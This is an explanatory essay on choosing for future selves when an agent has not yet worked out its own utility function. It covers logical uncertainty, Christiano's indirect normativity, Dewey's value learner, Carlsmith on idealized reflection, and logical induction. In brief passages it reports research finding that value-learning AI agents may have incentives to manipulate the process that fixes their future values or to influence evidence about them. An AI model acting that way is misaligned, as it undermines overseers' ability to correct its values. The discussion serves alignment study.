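# Choosing for future selves when one's own utility function is not yet worked out

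## What it means not to know one's own utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent choosing under uncertainty prefers the option with the highest expected number. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a machine. An agent can have a definite utility function without knowing which numbers it assigns, although most accounts of rational choice assume that the agent can consult it. The function may follow from something the agent already has, such as a written definition or a computer program, but the agent may not have done enough calculation to work it out. If the calculation will take until tomorrow and an opportunity is open today, the agent has to decide how much to settle now and how much to leave to its future self.

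### Utilities, subgoals and future selves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, opens with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry but burdened with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has a utility of 0, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the act:

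$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella yields a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so with a 0.6 probability of rain its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep their order, but leaving the umbrella would yield 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, and the walker should leave it at home. So a walker who knows only how she ranks the three outcomes doesn't know enough about her utility function to choose. She also needs to know how the gaps in utility between them compare. She needs to know nothing more about the function, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the choice.

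Contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of preference, so an agent who does not know her own utility function does not know her own preferences. People are at least partly in this position. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, points out that nobody can write out the whole network of things they value and where each gets its value, and that finding out takes "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), discussing the philosopher L. A. Paul, explains that an agent can follow the usual advice of decision theory only if she has access to her probabilities and utilities. If she does not know the utility of an outcome, she cannot work out the value of the acts that might lead to it.

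Much of what people want is a subgoal, something they pursue because they expect it to serve a further aim. Yudkowsky's example is a man who wants chocolate, so he wants to reach the supermarket, so he wants to drive, so he puts his car keys in his pocket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out again. He wanted them only because of what he believed they would lead to. A subgoal becomes dangerous when someone pursues it without knowing or caring what it was for. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an agent that wants money in order to save the world and sets up a helper whose only aim is to make money. The helper may come up with plans that make a lot of money but wreck the world.

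That helper is one kind of future self, if the term covers both later stages of an agent and the successors it builds. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. Either way, the present agent has to rely on something it does not fully control. A future self may also know more than the present agent, have different values, or both.

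An agent can regain some control over its future choices by binding itself, which means acting now to remove some of its later options or make them less attractive. A guest who hands her car keys to the host before her first drink removes the option of driving home. A saver who picks an account with a penalty for early withdrawal can still withdraw early, but it will cost more. The guest binds herself because she expects to judge badly later. An agent that is still working out what it values expects its later self to know better, so it matters a great deal exactly what the agent doesn't know.

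### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer runs but not what it will output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of example to distinguish two types of uncertainty. If the output depends on a coin toss she did not see, she has empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which state the world is in, and only an observation will remove it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not worked that out, she has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows. She can remove it by calculation, without learning anything new about the world.

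In daily life people handle both kinds in much the same way. Asked whether some very distant digit of pi is odd, most would say the chances are even, and they would take or refuse bets accordingly. Standard probability theory does not allow this. One of its rules is that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$, since every possibility in which $A$ holds is also one in which $B$ holds. Let $\varphi$ stand for the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that it is true. Then arithmetic guarantees it, so there is no consistent possibility in which 1 + 1 = 2 and $\varphi$ is false. It follows that 1 + 1 = 2 implies $\varphi$, and that

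$$P(\varphi) \ge P(1+1=2) = 1.$$

A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum. If the digit is something else, the same reasoning applied to the denial of $\varphi$ gives $\varphi$ a probability of exactly 0. Both cases rule out the sensible estimate for an uncomputed digit, which is about one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

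The assumption at fault is logical omniscience, which holds that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate it with a ball that drops into a box, passes through a very complicated contraption, and leaves by one of two chutes. In standard theory, a reasoner can be unsure which contraption is in the box. But once she knows, she is assumed to know where the ball will come out, however many levers and ramps she would have to trace.

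One repair is to apply the rule about implications only after the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't tell her what probability to use before she has the proof, which is what she wanted to know. Another repair is to admit "impossible possibilities", such as a world in which a deterministic contraption sends the ball down a chute it never actually uses. Soares and Fallenstein consider this the natural extension, but it requires deciding which impossibilities to include and how probable each one is. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues propose, is a more recent attempt to supply such probabilities.

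Logical uncertainty also affects reasoning outside pure mathematics. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* notes that a reasoner has to know what a hypothesis predicts to weigh evidence for it. Working out those predictions requires logic. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is certain of a complete mathematical description of its universe but still unsure of most of what that description implies. The agent's own utility function could be among the things it is unsure of.

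### Four conditions that look alike

Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may be in any of several conditions. These conditions feel similar, and an agent could assign the same odds in more than one of them, but the reasons for waiting are quite different in each.

An agent may not know its own utility function because it lacks an observation. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a machine aims to realise, as far as it can, the values that somebody has described in a sealed envelope. The machine can make informed guesses from what it knows about the writer, but the straightforward remedy is to open the envelope. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the everyday example of a person who wants to help a friend but does not know what the friend needs. She acts on her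 best guess while trying to learn more about the friend's situation.

**The agent has the definition of its utility function but has not computed the result.** Suppose a donor has decided to support whichever of two hospitals scores higher on a formula she wrote. She has the formula and all the figures, but she has not done the arithmetic. She needs no more information. The formula and figures already determine which hospital scores higher, so if she guesses, she can be wrong.

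Working out one's values differs from making them up because a guess about them can be wrong. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, illustrates the difference with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3 on an ordinary calculator, it computes 2 + 3, so a fault in the circuits can produce a wrong answer. The other calculator computes "what does this calculator output when you press 2, + and 3?", so whatever it displays is correct. He holds that people are like the ordinary calculator, except that they cannot inspect their own wiring to find out what the question is. If the definition of a person's values is somewhere in her brain and she cannot inspect it, she lacks an observation as well as a computation.

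Petersen discusses an argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that neither of these conditions can hold for final values, the values an agent holds for their own sake. According to the argument, learning a value means correcting it against some further standard, so that standard was the agent's final value all along and the value it learned was only a subgoal. Bostrom's answer, as Petersen reports it, is that learning changes only the agent's beliefs about its goal, so the machine has the same goal before and after it opens the envelope. This answer seems sound as far as it goes, and it makes the phrase "not knowing one's own utility function" more precise. The agent knows its function under one description, "whatever the envelope describes" or "whatever the formula yields", but not under the description it needs for choosing, which is a set of numbers attached to outcomes. However, everything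 the agent learns about its values now depends on the fixed description, and if that description misstates what the agent cares about, learning more will not correct the error.

**There is no settled fact to find.** Someone drawn to both a life of contemplation and a life of pleasure may ask which contains more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility compares an ascetic monk with a happy libertine and allows that there may be no good answer, even though assigning utilities to the two lives forces a comparison. Goods that can't be ranked on a common scale are called incommensurable. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists them among the four major challenges to that theory. If there is no answer, the person may gain something by waiting, but she won't find one. She may also be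 unable to tell whether the question has no answer or is just very hard, since she would expect years of reflection without a result in either case. An agent that mistakes an absent fact for a hidden one can therefore keep searching indefinitely.

**The agent's values will change.** A twenty-year-old hitchhiker who cares nothing for comfort may foresee that she will care about it a great deal at fifty. She need not be ignorant of anything, since she knows what she values now and may have a fair idea of what she will value later. But her later self, however well informed, will use what it knows to pursue different goals. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) finds that artificial agents designed to acquire their values over time can have a motive to manipulate the process that selects their future values, because they follow their current ones.

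It can be hard to tell whether a person's values have changed or she has finished computing the values she already had. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He asked whether a person whose preferences shift meant different things by "I should" before and after, or was mistaken at one of those times, and what to say if the shift came only from better information or arguments. If the later self has corrected an error, the earlier self has every reason to leave it free to choose. If the later self simply wants different things, the earlier self may have reason to bind it. Yudkowsky leans towards seeing such shifts as corrections, at least when they come about through moral argument. He grants that arguments can alter even people's most basic values and their sense of what counts as a moral argument, but he holds that all of this grows from a particular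 starting point. Whether a given change grew from that starting point must still be judged case by case, and the self who judges has an interest in the outcome.

### An illustration: program C and two projects

In this invented example, an agent has the complete code of a program C, whose output determines the agent's values. The agent's utility function is $U_A$ if C outputs 0 and $U_B$ if C outputs 1. These are its candidate utility functions, the ones that may be its own given what it has worked out so far. The agent cannot finish running C before tomorrow, but from what it understands of the code, it gives output 0 a probability of 0.6 and output 1 a probability of 0.4.

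The agent can carry out one project, once. Project A is valuable if the agent's values are $U_A$ and worthless if they are $U_B$, and the reverse is true of project B. Delay makes the outcome slightly worse.

| | C outputs 0 (values are $U_A$) | C outputs 1 (values are $U_B$) |
|---|---|---|
| Project A today | 10 | 0 |
| Project B today | 0 | 10 |
| Project A tomorrow | 9 | 0 |
| Project B tomorrow | 0 | 9 |

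In the table, a 10 under $U_A$ counts as equally good as a 10 under $U_B$. This is a stipulation, because the two functions have no common unit of their own. Each can be stretched or shifted without affecting the choices it supports.

The agent's ignorance is purely logical. C has a definite output that the agent could learn by finishing the computation, without new evidence, and nothing that happens overnight will change which function is the agent's own. The agent may still doubt that its future self will finish running C or act on the output. Because of these doubts, it could sign a contract today that holds its future self to project A, giving up the chance to let C's output decide. It has to choose now whether to start one of the projects based on the current odds, bind its future self to one of them, or wait and leave that self free to choose.

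## Utility functions that can be defined before they can be evaluated

Program C is invented, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a real definition of the same kind. He wanted to state a goal for a powerful machine that would reflect what a human cares about, which nobody can write out. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) therefore describes a process for working out those values and defines them as whatever that process yields. The term "indirect normativity" comes from Bostrom. More generally, an indirect definition fixes a utility function as the result of some process, such as idealized reflection, without listing the function's values.

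### Values as the output of reflection

Christiano begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain. Nobody knows enough neuroscience to write out such a model, so he specifies it indirectly too, as the simplest model consistent with a record of what the person took in and how they responded. He then describes an imaginary environment that gives the modelled person powerful resources and centuries to think about what is good. $U$ is whatever utility function the person settles on at the end. It is well defined even if nobody builds the environment or runs the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to the statement "let $n$ be the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which defines $n$ in a few symbols although nobody can count that far.

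The comparison is useful because mathematicians already know a lot about $n$. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes below a large number $N$ is roughly $N/\ln N$, so about one in every $8.8 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers below $2^{2^{100}}$ is prime. This estimate of $n$ is accurate to a minute fraction of a percent, but it doesn't indicate whether $n$ is odd or even. An agent with Christiano's $U$ might similarly be nearly certain that the person would condemn torture for amusement, but have no idea what the person would conclude about the ideal population size.

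Christiano claimed that his goal was, as far as he knew, the first to be stated precisely without it being obvious that a machine pursuing it would do something terrible. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. Because the goal is precise, critics can say exactly what they object to. One objection is that a machine might become powerful without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. Another is that the definition depends on what a person would decide in circumstances very unlike any a human has lived through. After centuries of thought in an artificial environment, the modelled person may be a poor guide to what the original person cares about.

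### Defining the decision theory indirectly as well

Even an agent that knew $U$ would need a decision theory, a rule for getting from utilities and probabilities to a choice. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests leaving this to reflection too. He starts with $U(w)$, defined as how good he would judge a possible world $w$ to be after an idealized process of reflection. A machine acting for him would then choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

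$$\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid do(a)],$$

the expected utility of the world given that the machine does $a$. But this expression has no definite meaning until somebody decides which probabilities to give the possible worlds and how to interpret "given that the machine does $a$", a matter on which decision theorists disagree.

So he replaces the function on worlds with a function on actions. Let $U'(a)$ be how good he would judge action $a$ to be after idealized reflection, and let the machine choose the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U'(a)]$. If reflection would lead him to accept a particular decision theory, he would use that theory when judging the actions, so nobody has to pick one beforehand.

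Christiano admits that this feels like cheating but thinks it isn't. The machine must still reason well about the consequences of its actions, but its designers avoid committing to one philosophical account of that reasoning. Christiano also suspects that $U'$ is easier to define than $U$. To evaluate a whole world, a person might have to think for so long that they became someone quite different, whereas actions are more familiar.

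Christiano argues that the reflecting person only needs to be as wise as the machine, and doesn't have to foresee every consequence of every action. If the machine can't predict a good consequence of an action, it also can't predict that the person would approve of the action for that reason, so a wiser judge wouldn't change its choice. He is less confident about how the proposal would work inside a capable machine. Such a machine probably won't score its actions one by one. It will have to decide what to think about and keep many parts working together, and maximizing $\mathbb{E}[U(w)]$ may be a useful way to organize them. It is unclear whether maximizing $\mathbb{E}[U'(a)]$ could also organize them. Christiano considers this uncertainty the best reason to study decision theory now, though a weaker reason than people often assume.

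An agent also can't delegate everything in this way. The expectation in $\mathbb{E}[U'(a)]$ is the agent's present estimate of a utility it has not worked out. The agent can leave the question of what makes an action good to later reflection, but it needs a way to estimate that utility now in order to act. An agent with an indirect decision theory therefore also needs a direct one, at least for the time being.

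### Dewey's value learner

Daniel Dewey's value learner, a design from 2011, acts on estimates of this sort. *Value learning*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, quotes his proposal to give an agent a pool of possible utility functions in place of a single one. Each function has a probability that depends on the agent's interaction history, which is the record of everything it has observed and done. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent considers every history that might come about and weighs each by how likely its action would make it. It evaluates each history using the probabilities it would give to the utility functions if that history occurred. In simplified notation, it chooses

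$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_i P(U_i \mid h)\,U_i(h),$$

where $h$ is a complete history and the $U_i$ are the candidate utility functions.

The inner sum is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose an envelope contains either a wish for forests or a wish for libraries, and the agent starts with even odds. A new forest is worth 10 if the writer wished for forests and 0 otherwise. In a history where the agent plants the forest without learning anything more, the inner sum is 0.5 × 10 = 5. In a history where it first finds the writer's enthusiastic diaries about trees, its confidence in the wish for forests might rise to 0.9, and the same forest counts for 9. The agent is therefore not using a frozen mixture, a weighted average of candidates whose weights never change. (Because its actions affect which evidence it sees, it can also have an incentive to influence the verdict.)

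$P(U_i \mid h)$ is meaningful only if some fact makes one of the candidates correct. Bostrom, who adapts Dewey's design, calls the description of that fact the value criterion. In his envelope example, the correct function is the one the writer described. Petersen points out that an agent with this criterion would have little reason to harm people before opening the envelope, since it would think it fairly probable that the writer had objected to that. Another possible criterion is whatever humans would find most rewarding, with human behaviour as the evidence. Christiano's process of reflection could also serve as a criterion.

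Bostrom concedes that no computer could carry out the full calculation, and Petersen adds that the design moves most of the difficulty into writing down a good criterion. There is a further problem if the criterion is a computation. If the agent's history already contains the whole code of program C, standard probability theory requires $P(U_A \mid h)$ to be 0 or 1, for the same reason that it requires certainty about the digits of pi. Dewey's formula can represent an agent waiting to open an envelope, but to represent one waiting for a calculation to finish, it needs probabilities that can stay between 0 and 1 even when the evidence logically determines the answer.

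### Hume's dilemma and two answers to it

The value criterion brings back the argument that nobody can learn a final value. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, calls it Hume's dilemma and applies it to Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to value good cheer above money. If Scrooge had a reason to change, the standard behind that reason was his real final goal all along. Otherwise the change was arbitrary, like generosity caused by a blow to the head, which nobody would call learning.

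Bostrom answers that the agent's goal stays fixed and only its beliefs about that goal change. This amounts to accepting the first half of the dilemma but denying that it does any harm. On this account, Scrooge always wanted to be happy and discovered that cheer would make him happier than money. The answer is right for the agent with program C but less convincing for Scrooge. Petersen quotes Aristotle's remark that it "seems a platitude" to call happiness the chief good, and that people still want a clearer account of what happiness is. If the word "happiness" leaves open whether a contented miser is happy, Scrooge has to make his goal more definite, as well as learn how to achieve it, before he can find out which life he wanted.

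Philosophers known as specificationists hold that people can reason about how to fill in an end that is too abstract to act on. They consider this part of practical reasoning, and see no sharp line between finding out what one's final ends are and finding the means to a vaguer end. On Petersen's account, the standard for a good specification is overall coherence. He compares the task to planning the tables at a wedding. The hosts score how well each pair of guests gets on and look for the arrangement with the highest total, with no guest guaranteed a seat. Similarly, a person looks for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best, and any of them may have to change. Petersen argues that coherence can escape Hume's dilemma because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal.

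Petersen also discusses Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Columbia University who had to decide whether to accept a job at Harvard. Petersen invents these scores to show the difficulty:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

With equal weights, Columbia wins by 20 points to 19. If Raiffa gives the three columns weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard has the higher weighted average, 6.7 against 6.1. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 6.9 to 6.1. The choice therefore depends on the weights, which the scores don't determine. The real Raiffa and his wife scored and weighed ten objectives. They then tested their decision by committing to it in every way except formally and seeing how they slept for a week. Petersen thinks people fret over such choices because they believe that some ways of balancing their aims would be better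 for them than others. He takes this as a sign of a complex value behind the simpler ones, even if nobody has specified it yet.

It is doubtful that this answer differs from Bostrom's. In his later paper, *Machines learning values*, Petersen allows that one could call maximal coherence the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable goal. In that case, specificationism does end the regress with a fixed goal, but one with so little content that it rules out very little. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Coherence can also be too easy to achieve. Someone who wants grapes that are out of reach can remove the tension by building a ladder, or by deciding that the grapes are probably sour. Petersen calls the second response "thinkful wishing" and recognizes it as a danger for any agent that adjusts its goals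 to fit its beliefs.

These difficulties would matter less if people's existing values tightly constrained one another, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues they do. On this view, human values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can infer more without seeing each one in the person's behaviour. If that is correct, a vague end comes with more guidance than its wording suggests. Still, an observer could predict most of Raiffa's values and find that two sets of weights fit them equally well. Raiffa would then have to decide between the two sets, because there would be nothing further to infer.

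### Whether reflection finds values or makes them

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people are often in this position. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because the person would value it after some idealization, such as learning all the facts or reflecting until their views cohere. Defenders of this view tend to treat uncertainty about a person's values as logical uncertainty about a computation the person is already running. Carlsmith doubts people are running such a computation.

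He asks the reader to imagine a robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check the slot to confirm that its values hadn't changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that idealization is supposed to make coherent. So nobody can identify the right idealization by checking that it preserves a person's values, because what those values are depends on which idealization is right.

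Full information may not be a neutral standard, because a version of Carlsmith who had it would need an enormous mind. He imagines one with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. This being can't explain to him why that would be better than a field of happy puppies. The order in which a person learns things could also affect what they end up valuing. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading the novel would teach her something or brainwash her, and further facts about the novel won't settle the question.

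She could choose an idealization by consulting her own opinions about how to reflect, but those opinions may conflict, and if she treats them as final, nothing can show that they are mistaken. She could ask which idealization her idealized self would choose, but this is circular. Requiring that the resulting self approve of the process doesn't help much either, since successful brainwashing might leave its victim grateful for it. Carlsmith concludes that an idealized self has only as much authority as the person grants it. If a man learns that ideal reflection would turn him into a Voldemort, he can reject both that self and the process that led to it. Working out one's values therefore partly involves creating them.

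This objection applies to Christiano's definition even though the definition is precise. Suppose two versions of it differ only in whether the modelled person spends the first century reading philosophy or arguing with friends. Each version yields exactly one utility function. If the two functions differ, precision gives no reason to follow one rather than the other.

The best reply is that idealizations don't have to agree about everything to be worth consulting. Christiano's approach is to let deliberation continue until it has probably converged, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that most reasonable procedures would lead to similar places. Even if they diverge, he thinks nearly all of them may have a good deal in common. Hardly any plausible version of a person would want to devote their life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so a person who did so would be making a mistake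 by any standard they could recognize. Such cases can be clear even if idealizations disagree about others, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes.

This reply seems right but limited, and it gives an agent a reason to wait on questions where its idealized selves would probably agree. If the agent's values are still entirely open, it also loses nothing by betting on agreement, since if the procedures disagree then all their answers are equally good. This isn't true of a person with firm convictions. She could give them up for the accidental result of one procedure among many, and by her present values that would be a real loss. The agent with program C avoids the problem because the example stipulates that C has authority over its values. A person who wanted to be in the same position would have to grant some process that authority herself.

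### When no program can evaluate the function

A computer could run program C to the end, and Christiano intended his definition to correspond to code that would yield an answer after an absurdly long time. Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that an agent's preferences need not meet even this condition. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a utility function assigns numbers to complete descriptions of the world and is computable. A utility function is computable if some program can take a complete description and a margin of error, print a number within that margin of the correct utility, and then stop.

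His counterexample is an agent with a button that it can press on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. An endless string of digits can describe the whole future, with a 1 for the day on which the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. Suppose some program could compute the utility of any such string to within 1. Given a string of all zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 and stop, say after reading the first thousand digits. Given a string with a thousand zeros and then a 1, it would read the same thousand digits and print the same number, but the correct utility is 10. The same argument works for any number of digits, so no such program can exist.

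The preference itself is quite ordinary. Someone who wants to make peace with an estranged brother one day, and doesn't much mind when, has something like it, except that people don't live forever. Demski would rather keep such preferences and give up the requirement that utility be a computable function of worlds. He draws on a framework by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values to events, such as "I press the button this week", and need not consider complete worlds at all. The values have to fit together. For any events $E$ and $A$,

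$$U(E) = \frac{U(E \wedge A)\,P(E \wedge A) + U(E \wedge \neg A)\,P(E \wedge \neg A)}{P(E)}.$$

In words, the value of an event is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by how probable they are.

Suppose the agent with the button assigns probability 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. These add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it, so the expected utility at the start is 0. After $n$ days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is $1/(2^n + 1)$. The expected utility falls to −6 after two days and to about −9.98 after ten. Pressing the button is worth 10 on any day, so the agent should press it at once. It can work this out with simple arithmetic, without inspecting an infinite string.

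Demski would go further and combine this approach with logical induction. The agent would keep revising its estimates of value. Nobody should be able to exploit these estimates easily through a series of bets, but they would not need a finished utility function behind them. He thinks this may suit the way people reflect. An economist and a hippie divide the world up quite differently, so reconciling their values takes philosophical work, and he sees no reason to assume that such work must ever be complete.

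Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and thinks it is more useful to understand simple cases thoroughly before generalizing. She points out that functions like the one in the button example can leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose each day of delay made pressing the button worth slightly more, up to some limit. Every plan to press it on a particular day would be worse than a plan to press it a day later, but an agent that never pressed it would get the worst result of all.

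Kosoy also objects that estimates about events may be no easier to compute. In her example, somebody picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. Anyone can find out what happens on day $n$ by running the program for $n$ steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts, and no algorithm can compute it. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework also does not specify what language the agent should use to describe events or how observations should change the events' values. Kosoy argues that Demski has not shown that logical induction can fill these gaps.

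Demski says that when there is no best plan, an agent can aim to keep its losses within a bound. He has also conceded that he did not make a very good case against utility functions in general, and only offered a plausibly more useful alternative to one particular view of them. Kosoy's criticisms don't refute that more modest conclusion. In some cases an agent can compare its options using estimates about events, even though no program could evaluate the complete worlds those options lead to. But in the button example the agent started with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the requirement that values fit together would have allowed many others.

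## Probabilities over candidate utility functions, and choosing with them

The agent with program C has the same gap in its reasoning as the agent with the button. It gives output 0 a probability of 0.6, but 0.7 or 0.2 would have fitted the rest of its beliefs just as well. Before it uses its probabilities to choose between the two projects, it needs a reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another.

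### Prices on unproved statements

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The method adapts an old test, under which a person's probabilities make sense only if no bookmaker can use them to take her money for certain. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.5, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets for 110 cents and will pay out 100 whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 10 cents.

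This test, immunity to bad bets, is too strict for mathematical claims. A bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi can win money from anyone who hasn't, however sensible their odds, so only a logically omniscient reasoner would pass. Demski and Garrabrant therefore ask what else could make mathematical reasoning good. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the test but limit the bookmaker.

"Logical Induction" describes the agent's beliefs as a market. Every statement in a formal language, such as "C outputs 0", has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent posts a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 60 cents on day $n$ means the agent gives the statement a probability of 0.6 that day. Meanwhile a slow deductive process, such as a program that works through all possible proofs in order of length, keeps adding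 to a list of theorems.

The bookmakers in this market are computer programs called traders, which read the prices and place orders. A trader can make money without knowing whether a statement is true. If shares in "C outputs 0" cost 60 cents and shares in its denial cost 30, a trader can buy one of each for 90 cents, and one of them is sure to pay a dollar. A trader's daily running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days, so it can't simply run every slow computation to the end.

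A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it can lose and no limit to what it can gain. More exactly, trader $T$ exploits the prices $P$ if the set of values

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n = 1, 2, \ldots,\; W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \,\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $T_i(P)$ is the trade on day $i$, and $D_n$ is the list of theorems on day $n$. Each $W$ is a way of labelling all statements true or false that $D_n$ has not yet ruled out, and the expression in braces is what the trader's cash and shares are worth if $W$ is right. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the statement appears on the list of theorems, the trader gains 50 cents every day, and it never risked more than it spent before that. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits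 them, and a logical inductor is a process that produces such prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can do this. Roughly, the program lists the efficient traders, gives them budgets, and adds up the orders of more and more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders earn at most a tiny profit. To guarantee that such prices exist, the traders' orders must change continuously with prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at any other price, when it is false. A trader whose orders change continuously must move gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so at some price it does neither.

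Under this criterion, if a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, even if its proof will take far longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the later ones. If the statements in a series are true with a certain frequency, and no trader can find a pattern in which ones are true, the prices approach that frequency. So a share in "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" ends up at about 10 cents for large $n$. The agent's 0.6 could arise in a similar way. If C comes late in a long series of similar programs, 60 percent of which output 0 in no discernible pattern, then 60 cents is about the right price for "C outputs 0".

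Utilities are numbers, so the agent also needs expected values. Let $X$ be a number between 0 and 1 that the agent can define but has not computed, such as the utility of some act on a suitable scale. Its expected value on day $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} P_n\big(X > i/k\big),$$

where $k$ sets the precision and grows by one each day. With $k = 4$, the agent looks up the prices of the statements that $X$ is greater than 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If these are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected value is their average, 0.55. It might seem simpler to multiply each possible value by its price and add up the results. But an agent that hasn't yet worked out that $X$ has only one value could put high prices on several values at once, and the total might exceed 1. The average of the four prices never can.

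### Where the guarantees run out

Logical induction guarantees good prices only eventually. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so a market could post absurd prices for its first million days and still satisfy the criterion. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could take any statement and any level below a dollar, and give a day after which the price would stay above that level if the statement were a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of any statement that isn't a theorem settles below a dollar, so for some level the price would be too low after the given day. One could then find out whether any statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking for such a price, and no program can do that.

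*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes it as only a partial solution. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. The agent with program C has one day, and no theorem guarantees that the probability it assigns to "C outputs 0" will be any good by then. The agent can't direct the inductor's computation toward C either, because the algorithm works through all statements and all traders in a fixed way, regardless of which questions are worth thinking about.

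For an agent that is unsure of its values, lack of feedback could be a worse problem than lack of time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error in a series of prices shrinks to zero if a fast program can find out whether the earlier statements were true before the market has to price the next one. They also describe a series in which such feedback is of little use. The statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and one remote digit of pi determines whether all the statements in a block are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each statement, but a run of a billion true ones would make the agent's record look terrible. Questions about an agent's values can be linked in this way, since the single output of C settles all of them.

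If a utility function is the result of centuries of imagined reflection, as in Christiano's definition, the agent may never learn whether that function ranks forests above libraries, and shares in the statement that it does may never pay. Traders can still correct some mistakes in the prices of such shares. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. Neither statement is provable, but a proof appears that at least one of them is true. The shares cost 5 dollars in total and are now worth at least 10, so traders could exploit a market that kept offering them at those prices.

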